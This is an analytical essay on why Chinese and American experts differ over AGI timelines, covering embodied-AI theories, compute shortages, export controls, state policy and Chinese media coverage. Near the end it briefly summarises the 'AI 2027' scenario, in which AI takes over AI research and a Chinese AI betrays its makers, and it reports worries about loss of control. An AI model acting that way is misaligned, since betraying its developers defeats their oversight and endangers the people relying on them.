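Zhu Song-chun wants AI to be built on "small data, big tasks". He describes the approach behind language models as "big data, small task", because they are trained on trillions of words to do one simple task, predicting the next word. In Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an interview for a state-run Chinese financial news site, he says a general system must be able to take on an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values instead of following patterns in data. Small children do all of this after seeing very little of the world, and Zhu's institute modelled its test for general AI on developmental tests for infants.

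Zhu's argument is also political. He told Yuan that an American-dominated story about AI presents data, computing power and chips as barriers other countries can't overcome, which discourages them and draws investment to the United States. A theory in which those things matter less suits China, which gives Chinese scientists a reason to find it appealing whether or not it is right. Qian suspects that a shortage of chips helped to produce the embodied theory.

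The embodied loop runs more slowly because some of its steps can't be sped up. In the invented example, if building and deploying improved robots takes at least nine months per generation, six generations take at least four and a half years, however good the software gets. Companies can collect data faster by running many robots at once, and Qian describes training centres, funded by local governments, where people steer hundreds of robots through everyday tasks. But each retrained model still has to act in the physical world, where a task such as folding laundry can only go so fast. This limit applies less to Zhu's approach, because the simulated child Tong Tong can run faster than real time.

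### Where the theories part

Zhang Bo's first two stages closely resemble what American laboratories have been building since 2023, so the theories differ mainly in what comes next. Anthropic expects robotics to "quickly follow recursive intelligence", because automated researchers could turn to robots once they finish with software. In the embodied theory, robots come before general intelligence, because the system needs what the robots learn.

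The underlying disagreement is about where new knowledge can come from. Wu is right that a fixed collection of human writing runs out, but models can get beyond it without robots. A computer can run a program against tests or check a mathematical proof line by line, which quickly gives a model feedback that nobody wrote down in advance. The American route depends on this kind of feedback being enough to produce abilities that carry over to other areas. If it isn't, the laboratories could end up with models that are superb at programming and mathematics but can't do much else.

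### What Chinese scientists say is wrong with language models

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, tried to document Chinese doubts more systematically. They gathered public statements by leading scientists and plans by national and local governments, then searched for papers on both general AI and language models, published since 2021 by mainly Chinese teams. They found 78 papers and discarded 15 as off topic. Their subject expert picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of work on faults that keep language models from becoming general.

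Many of the criticisms concern reasoning. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, said that language models reason weakly and can't detect when or why they are wrong. Zhu said they lack causal and mathematical reasoning, and compared China's progress with them to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now heads an institute at Tsinghua, complained that the models don't truly understand the physical world. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of AI, wanted systems that take in information from several senses in real time instead of learning from static data. Other criticisms were that the models use too much data and computing power, and that they tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. Zeng Yi, the brain researcher behind the 2021 survey of Chinese opinion, thinks that only a system built like the human brain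 can reach general intelligence.

Hannas and colleagues infer that major parts of China's AI community doubt that making language models larger or giving them more kinds of data can lead to general intelligence, and are pursuing other routks with state support. They compare this with China's early bet on solar panels and warn that the United States could be slow to change course if language models fall short.

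The study shows that eminent Chinese scientists hold these doubts and do research that fits them, but it doesn't show how common the doubts are, because Hannas and colleagues looked for criticism and did not count the scientists who disagreed with it. Some of the 24 papers are about adapting language models with fewer resources or making them better at learning from examples, and a researcher who works on such faults may well believe that language models can lead to general intelligence. Zhu co-wrote six of the 24, so a quarter of the list comes from one man's research programme. There is no matching search of American papers, but one would surely have found plenty of criticism too. Hannas and colleagues themselves say that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of experts elsewhere.

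### Western critics and Chinese believers

The best-known critic of language models is Yann LeCun, a French-American winner of the Turing Award. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and regards language models as a dead end. In November 2026 he defended this view by comparing the data a model and a child take in, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) explains for Chinese readers. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) at about three bytes each, or close to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

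The comparison is in bytes, and much of what a child sees is repetition. Children born blind also develop general intelligence, though they have bodies and other senses. Leading models, meanwhile, no longer learn from text alone. LeCun also has experimental evidence. In October he and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). His argument is very close to Wu's and Zhang Bo's, though he reached it without working in Beijing.

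Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, a leading Western laboratory, holds a similar view. According to IT之家, he thinks language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and wants AI to build physical intuition in simulated worlds before it writes equations or code. DeepMind is also building its own world models.

Several leading Chinese figures keep language models at the centre. Qian's exceptions are Yao, who treats large models as the core of everything that follows; Zhipu, which puts coding agents at the centre while starting to invest in physical AI; and DeepSeek, which shows no clear interest in robots. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, wants models to be "embodied in the world" but also thinks scaling has a long way to go. Qian says Chinese researchers have no agreed route to general intelligence but are united in rarely presenting coding as the whole answer.

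A person's theory of how AGI will be reached doesn't determine when they expect it, either. Zhu rejects the American route entirely and says the first AGI agent already exists. In the conference surveys up to 2023, researchers with Asian first degrees expected human-level machines sooner than other researchers did, which would be odd if a belief in slow, embodied learning were widespread among Chinese scientists. The embodied theory probably helps explain why particular scientists and advisers dismiss American timelines, but it explains a difference between the two countries much less well, because people in both countries hold both theories.

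### The evidence of 2026

Hannas and colleagues finished their study in January 2025, when critics could still point to basic errors in reasoning. Mathematics has since become the clearest test of that criticism. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. If the conjecture is true, all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Claude failed, but raised the share of these zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

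Just over three months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

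This makes it hard to maintain that systems built on language models can't do abstract reasoning. Zhu's remark about mathematical reasoning and Zheng's about weak logic no longer describe the best of these systems. Hannas and colleagues had argued that such models have no real reasoning engine and can't separate facts from inventions. A defender of that view could say that the Lean checker supplied the missing part by rejecting false steps. But in that case ordinary software was enough to repair the fault, without a new kind of AI modelled on the brain.

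The proof weakens LeCun's position less. In Seoul in October, he granted that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where he thinks sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). That description doesn't fit a proof that people had failed to find for 167 years, but his main point was about the physical world, which the proof doesn't address. He said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that does new tasks without training. Zhu's complaint about data also still applies, since Claude was trained on far more text than any mathematician has read before it helped to find the proof.

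A second test is whether AI is speeding up the work of making AI. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), spending 11 weeks on internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

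Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires a far larger speedup in the researchers' work. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must supply all of the extra progress, so it must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If those experiments matter as much as labour, output rises only with the square root of labour, so the researchers must be working as if they were four to nine times faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a speedup of about ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. She says that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing,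 a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

This is the best outside evidence so far that the American loop has started, but the estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. If the true figure is 1.1, there is little to explain, and Cotra's extrapolation loses its starting point. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and models have already shown in mathematics that they are strong at these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration, but an assessment of software research would not reveal a bottleneck in learning physical skills.

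The assessment may also do little to persuade anyone in Beijing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. People at American laboratories can compare METR's conclusion with what they see at work, but Chinese scientists have to trust a rival company and an American evaluator, so they could reasonably change their minds less.

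### Is there a "faith gap"?

Some observers think Chinese and American technologists differ in whether they believe in AGI at all, not just in how they expect to reach it. In *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), a conversation with a Chinese engineer, Afra Wang says that few people in China seem to believe in AGI, by which she means superintelligence. She argues that Silicon Valley treats technology as a force with its own direction, and that believing in AGI has become a sign of belonging there. Chinese founders, she says, ask whether a product will ship and make money, and use the word "AGI" for the prestige and subsidies it brings. The engineer, whom she calls H, agrees completely. He says China's intellectual climate doesn't encourage "technological faith" and can name only one true believer in the industry, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng.

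The evidence that Chinese researchers hold a different theory is thin. It consists of Wang's impressions and the opinion of one anonymous engineer, who was answering a question that already contained the claim. Wang's notes cite Julian Gewirtz, who finds the Communist Party less convinced about AGI than its American counterparts, and Matt Sheehan, who points out that AGI has no role in the AI+ policy. Both are writing about the state, and a government can ignore AGI while its scientists believe in it. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, provides better support. According to Qian, he contrasts China's practical aims with an American pursuit of AGI to answer philosophical questions about humans and superhumans. But Ren is describing priorities, not a theory of how to reach general intelligence, and he has a commercial interest in practical AI because Huawei sells it.

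Other evidence points the other way. Most of the Chinese AI scholars and developers in Zeng and Sun's survey thought strong AI was possible. Wu Yongming has called AGI a certainty. Zhu calls general AI the original purpose and ultimate goal of AI research. He also told Yuan that the mechanism of intelligence is rooted in "subjective idealism", which suggests that he is interested in more than shipping products. H reads LessWrong, an American forum where people have argued about superintelligence for years.

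According to H, Liang is certain that AGI must be sparse, meaning it should use only a small part of its network for any one task, as the brain seems to do. DeepSeek's designs follow from this belief. "Faith" also seems the wrong word here, because this is a technical belief about efficiency, and it fits neither the American route nor the embodied one.

The claim is also close to circular, because Wang infers a lack of belief from how Chinese founders talk about AGI, then uses it to explain why they talk that way. Kyle Chan's narrower observation, that Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, is easier to defend. We can't tell from what the companies say whether this reflects what their leaders believe or what investors, customers and officials like to hear.

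## How far do chips, money and markets explain the gap?

People may expect from AI roughly what their own resources make possible. A laboratory with a million advanced chips can test a new idea next week, while one with twenty thousand may have to wait months or drop it. Researchers at the two laboratories could easily come to different views of how fast AI can advance. On this explanation, Chinese experts sound cautious because China is short of chips and money, regardless of their views on language models or robots.

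Speakers discussed that shortage frankly and publicly at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on January 10, 2026. The moderator asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called even that "already very optimistic", according to ChinaTalk's translation. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) puts the figure at less than 20% and attributes it to researchers from several companies. But in the transcript, only Lin gives a number, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent calls the probability "quite high".

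Lin's main reason was compute. He thought the US might have ten to a hundred times as much as China. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on next-generation models, while his own side used most of its own just to meet delivery commitments. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening, because American companies keep many of their models closed.

The panel also blamed attitudes to risk. Lin recalled that wealthy Americans kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and said wealthy people in China would have preferred something safe. Yao saw the same caution among researchers. Chinese teams can reproduce a method within months once someone has proved it works, but few will take on a problem that may have no solution, such as continual learning (getting a model to keep learning after training). Lin and Tang thought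 younger researchers were becoming bolder.

The summit is good evidence that people in Chinese laboratories feel short of compute, but it is little evidence of when they expect AGI, because the moderator didn't ask when it would arrive. Someone could give Chinese companies a 20% chance of leading the world by 2030 and still expect an American company to reach AGI in 2028.

### How large is the shortage?

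The answer depends on whether one compares companies or countries. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the same family in July 2026, according to leaked minutes of a meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. OpenAI's total is almost 90 times as large, near the top of Lin's range. The comparison is rough, since the dates differ by half a year and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported them.

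The gap between the countries as a whole is much smaller. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates of China's total. One analyst counted chips and arrived at 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another added up the work that Chinese AI systems do and got 2.8 million, though that figure ranges from 1.9 to 5.6 million depending on how many chips are assumed to sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents, or five times the Chinese total.

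Lin's range is higher partly because China's chips are spread across many companies and few are used to train models. The second analyst estimated that the whole country had about 128,000 H100-equivalents dedicated to training. OpenAI alone devoted about half its compute to research and training in 2025, which would be nearly seven times that amount.

Chinese AI companies are also short of money. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which closed in late May 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and valued the company at about $54 billion before the new investment. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, so DeepSeek's whole round would cover less than two months of that spending. Larger companies show a similar contrast. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion in January 2026, about 27% of Nvidia's value, according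 to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

The six leading Chinese AI companies also earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports that 34 AI start-ups were bringing in nearly $80 billion a year in spring 2026, about half of it at Anthropic. The Information put DeepSeek's annualized revenue in July at $400 million or more.

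Still, Chinese investors have become less timid than Lin's remark about electric cars suggests. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state investment fund all joined DeepSeek's first round, although Liang supplied 20 billion yuan of it himself. A second round of the same size was under way by July, but DeepSeek itself suspended it days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition with the United States went viral, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

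### What the shortage costs in years

A shortage of compute can be expressed as a delay in years. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a laboratory with a fifth of the leader's compute is one year behind, and one with a twenty-fifth is two years behind. The delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's compute to the laboratory's, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The table applies this formula to both ends of Lin's range, at fivefold growth and at two slower rates.

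| Yearly growth in training compute | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |

The lowest rate is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast sales of AI computing power are growing. Training runs can grow faster than sales only for a while, by taking a larger share of the chips or running for longer.

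The calculation assumes that AGI requires a fixed amount of training compute, that both countries use compute equally well, and that the shortfall stays constant as both grow. It also assumes that a laboratory's largest training run falls short by the same factor as its total compute. At least one of these assumptions is too pessimistic about China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. If compute grows fivefold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a shortfall of only about 2.6 times. Chinese laboratories either get more out of each chip, partly by learning from methods that others have tested, or concentrate their chips on a few big runs. According to the minutes, DeepSeek estimates that it is 12 to 18 months behind.

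Suppose an American laboratory reaches AGI at the end of 2028. At fivefold growth, a Chinese laboratory with a tenth of the compute would follow in mid-2030, and one with a hundredth in late 2031. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the laboratory with a hundredth would get there around the start of 2034. Robin Li of Baidu considers 2034 the earliest possible year for AGI, but this calculation would support his forecast only if he meant AGI in China.

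A shortage of compute can explain why a Chinese expert expects China to reach AGI a few years after the United States, but not why that expert would think AGI is decades away for everyone. If anything, someone who thinks compute is decisive and that American laboratories have a hundred times more of it should expect the Americans to get there soon. A Chinese scientist who concludes that nobody is close must also have a reason to think more compute won't be enough.

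### How export controls affect expectations

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls affect forecasts most directly by slowing the growth of Chinese compute, which lengthens the delay over time. In the example above, suppose American training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Chinese compute grows only fourfold, and an American laboratory reaches AGI in two years. The delay for a Chinese laboratory that starts with a tenth of the compute then rises from 1.4 years to 2.0, and for one that starts with a hundredth, from 2.9 years to 3.6.

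The controls also make supply hard to predict. In late 2025, Washington approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below its best. Less than a year later, it moved against the renting of better chips abroad, the main way around the controls. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai in July 2026 that laboratories still trained the most advanced Chinese models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they used through offshore partners.

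The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies in those countries, and makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to get advanced chips made.

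Even specialists had trouble anticipating this rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A very large data centre takes about two years to build, and the rules may change twice in that time, so a Chinese laboratory planning for 2029 has to guess which rules will apply when the building opens.

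Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage. In January there were reports that it had urged some companies to pause H200 purchases and use Chinese chips instead. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The weak orders are only modest evidence of what Beijing expects. A government that expected AGI within three years would probably want every chip it could get, but Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad for most of that time.

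Opinions differ on how long the shortage will last. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably "many years behind". Practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin that Huawei's were about two generations behind, and Chinese contacts put usable domestic versions of the most advanced chipmaking machines about five years away. The DeepSeek minutes give a more optimistic account, describing Huawei's newest system, which links thousands of chips, as comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, with production capacity as the main limit. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese processors. Bessent was defending the controls and Liang was asking for money, so the practitioners' estimate is probably the most reliable. Anyone in China who expects the shortage to ease around 2030 has a reason to hope the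 race will still be open then.

### What customers will pay for

Chinese AI companies have commercial reasons to concentrate on applications. According to Fortune (2026), they have less capital and a smaller pool of profits at home than their American rivals, which pushes them towards low costs and quick products. Graylin found that Chinese customers pay for AI-generated video but hardly at all for text assistants, and that growth now comes from abroad. Yao said at AGI-Next that many AI products for businesses still start in the United States because companies there are more willing to pay.

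In the United States, revenue from coding tools helps pay for the next model, so much of the same work serves both a company's customers and its pursuit of AGI. A Chinese laboratory more often has to choose between products and AGI. This explains why its executives talk about products, but not why they would expect AGI later. A Chinese laboratory can still put AGI first, as Liang does at DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he has little interest in consumers, last year considered closing DeepSeek's consumer products, and thinks products will be trivial to make once general intelligence exists.

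CSIS finds contradictory evidence on whether the Chinese emphasis on applications has already produced a lead in adoption, as many American commentators assume. In a July 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found almost no difference in business use between Greater China (56%) and North America (57%). Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States.

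These surveys measure different things, so a country could lead on one and trail on another. China clearly leads in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 against 394,000 in the United States. The United States leads in cloud computing, which companies need to use AI software widely. A Chinese adviser who says that China should put applications first is therefore stating a priority, since China has no clear overall lead in applying AI.

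### Chips in one country, factories in the other

Qian argues that each country imagines AGI in a form that suits what it already has. The United States has plenty of chips, which suits a route through software, while China has plenty of factories, which suits a route through robots. China's lack of compute would be its central obstacle if coding agents were the main route, but its manufacturing becomes an advantage if robots are essential, and a slower route leaves time for its chips to improve. Qian thinks that scarcity, official interest in applications and sincere conviction probably developed together, and she doesn't treat the Chinese view as a mere excuse.

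The argument applies equally to Americans. A company that has promised to spend $50 billion on compute in a year needs investors to believe that compute will soon produce extraordinary results. CSIS makes a related argument about the wider economy, that American investors' expectation of imminent gains from AI justifies their spending.

But constraints can't have created the Chinese theory. Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI in the 1980s, decades before the export controls. Yann LeCun came to a similar view while working at Meta, one of the best-equipped companies in the world. Constraints more plausibly affect which existing ideas attract money and attention. A ministry or investor choosing between two respectable theories has good reason to prefer the one China has the resources to test.

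DeepSeek doesn't fit Qian's argument well. According to the minutes, Liang attributes every difference from the United States in talent, models and applications to compute, and says that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. If a shortage of compute led people to doubt its importance, Liang should doubt it too. But he plans to reach AGI through reasoning, agents, continual learning and a stage in which AI improves itself, leaving robots until last, and he considers world models a side issue. Liang had an interest in telling investors that money was what DeepSeek lacked, but he had also put 20 billion yuan of his own into the company.

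### Would more chips change anyone's mind?

A convenient belief can still be correct. One way to separate motivated belief from sound judgement is to ask experts when they expect AGI anywhere and when they expect it in China, then ask again after the supply of chips changes. If Huawei doubled its chip production, a Chinese scientist could sensibly predict an earlier date for China. The date for AGI anywhere should hardly change, because American laboratories would have the same chips as before. A scientist who had called AGI remote for everyone, but thought it much closer once China had the chips to compete, would have been basing the global forecast on China's position. For Americans, the equivalent test is whether laboratory heads lengthen their timelines when investors lose interest, or only when models stop improving.

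Nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions over time, so the evidence is indirect. In the October 2023 conference survey, a year after the chip export controls began, researchers with Asian first degrees still expected human-level machines sooner than everyone else. That counts against the idea that chip supply strongly affects expectations, but many of these researchers may have been working abroad, with American chips.

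Chinese laboratories have also adapted to the shortage since then. Graylin now calls it "a managed condition rather than a crisis", yet in July he still found them treating AGI as one long-term goal among several. If scarcity had been the main reason for their restraint, their language might have become more ambitious by then. But habit or commercial caution could also have kept it the same, and the November rule may bring the crisis back before the reason becomes clear.

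An American model may have influenced DeepSeek's plans more than access to chips did. The Information reported in June that Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted it to seek outside money for the first time, after three years of relying on Liang's. If the report is right, DeepSeek changed its plans because it saw what more compute could do, while its own chips were still scarce.

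## How do politics and institutions shape what experts say?

A professor in Beijing who talks about AGI may be addressing the ministry that funds their laboratory, while a founder in San Francisco may be addressing investors. If the ministry wants useful applications and the investors want a technology that changes everything, the two experts will sound far apart even if they privately expect AGI by the same date. Officials, editors and donors also choose which experts to listen to, and their choices can make a country look more united than it is.

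### What Chinese policy rewards

China's main AI programme, the AI+ initiative, is about getting people to use the technology. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) set targets for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The plan comes closest in a line supporting "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures, which could cover almost any research.

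Targets like these probably affect what people say, because a provincial governor can count the factories that use AI agents, but nobody can measure a province's progress towards AGI.

China's leaders have occasionally used the term but put little money behind it. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk says this was the first time the top leaders had used the phrase. A couple of months later, an opinion piece in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, defined it as systems able to do several tasks and said they were still at an early stage. The industry ministry listed it in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters about a hundred times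 that size.

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation reads the same policies very differently. He thinks AGI is a top priority for the Party and that the AI+ plan in effect makes "applied AGI" a national benchmark. His reading of the plan holds only if agents and general-purpose models count as AGI, since the plan doesn't use the term. His evidence from local governments is stronger. Beijing's city government published measures to promote 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence) in 2023, and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for it. A competition in Anhui drew more than 300 teams, and some winners could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars. A robotics company in Anhui therefore has good reason to call its product general AI, even where an adviser in the capital would sensibly talk about applications.

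State-backed laboratories describe their work in the terms of these programmes. Two national ministries and the Beijing city government back Zhu Song-Chun's institute, whose official task is "strategic, forward-looking, and foundational" research on agents with core human abilities. Beijing's measures and a Shanghai programme from April 2025 single out embodied and brain-inspired systems, the approaches that Zhu and Zeng Yi recommend. Scientists may be adapting their theories to the funding, but officials may equally have written the programmes after listening to the scientists.

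### Who briefs the Politburo

Zheng Nanning's lecture to the Politburo on April 25, 2025 is the best-documented case of an AI expert addressing China's leaders. These regular study sessions usually last about two hours, but one professor who lectured in 2013 said it took more than three months to prepare. According to ChinaTalk, Party staff choose the lecturer and work with them on the text, sometimes through three rehearsals. The sessions mostly spread views the leader already holds, so Zheng's selection shows what Xi Jinping wanted his colleagues to hear.

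Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), quotes Xi as wanting Chinese AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and does not single out AGI. Zheng's work and views fit that message. He works on computer vision and industrial robots, and has argued since at least 2016 for pursuing basic research and applications together. He has also told scientists not to join in hype about AI or play down its advances. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how provincial leaders hurried to show their agreement with Xi's priorities after the session.

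But the selection didn't exclude people who take advanced AI seriously. Zheng has named self-awareness and emotions as one of the field's three great challenges. Gao Wen, who in 2018 gave the only earlier Politburo lecture on AI, later co-wrote a paper on security risks from AGI. In February 2025 he wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong". At Zheng's session Xi himself spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Chinese experts can evidently raise the dangers of AI at the highest level. The published record doesn't show that anyone told the leaders when to expect AGI.

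Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said in early 2025 that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". In a staged debate published by ChinaTalk, the sceptic takes this as real caution about racing, and the believer takes it as reassurance meant for Americans. Ding could plausibly have meant both. Either way, a Chinese researcher who wants state support for a race to AGI now has to argue against a vice premier's words.

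### What Chinese media leave out

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In the story, Chinese spies steal an American model, Beijing gathers its researchers around a fictional company called DeepCent, and a Chinese AI eventually betrays its makers.

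Chinese summaries of the scenario appeared within a day. One, published on two large platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline in which AI catches up with human researchers in June 2027 and AGI arrives in July, but left out everything about China. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two of its authors. The excerpt included their debate about an intelligence explosion but not the part on racing with China. A post on a site for programmers, which had 24 views two weeks later, called the scenario science fiction and retold almost all of it, including the parts about Taiwan.

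The cuts look like censorship, but a nervous writer, an editor, a publisher or an official could have made them, and the finished articles don't show which. The state may never have intervened. The scenario's own website, which describes a coup against the Party, stayed open to readers in China without special software. Censors care most about material that could bring people onto the streets, and most of these posts had few readers. The sample is also only nine items, mostly from the first four days.

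The version published in The Paper that week kept the forecast by some Americans that AGI would arrive in July 2027, but did not include the material about China and its rivalry with the United States.

Chinese media made a similar distinction in September 2026. On September 10, the state-run site Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Two days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow down and Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Asked about the essay, the Foreign Ministry warned against "fearmongering" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing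 hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

After that, a Chinese scientist who publicly agreed with Amodei about the danger risked seeming to agree with him about the chips too. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) reports that Chinese engineers and safety specialists interviewed that month were well aware of existential risks, by their own account, but regarded loss of control as an American problem for now. One software entrepreneur would speak only anonymously because the subject was sensitive. Huawei sells the chips that Chinese AI developers would need to move faster. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into such risks, and said its makers might have to speed up to "also feel the risks", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

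Direct suppression is better documented on subjects closer to daily life than AGI. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media likened worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. China also bans independent trade unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. The article suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as a source of economic growth. That would help explain why there are few public complaints about jobs and accidents, but it isn't evidence that officials suppress views about AGI.

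Chinese experts may also face a subtler pressure when they discuss losing control of AI, because warning that nobody could control a superintelligence implies that the Party couldn't. Newtalk's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a later New York Times report, says many Chinese people find it almost unthinkable that the Party could lose control of a technology.

### Zeng Yi's warnings

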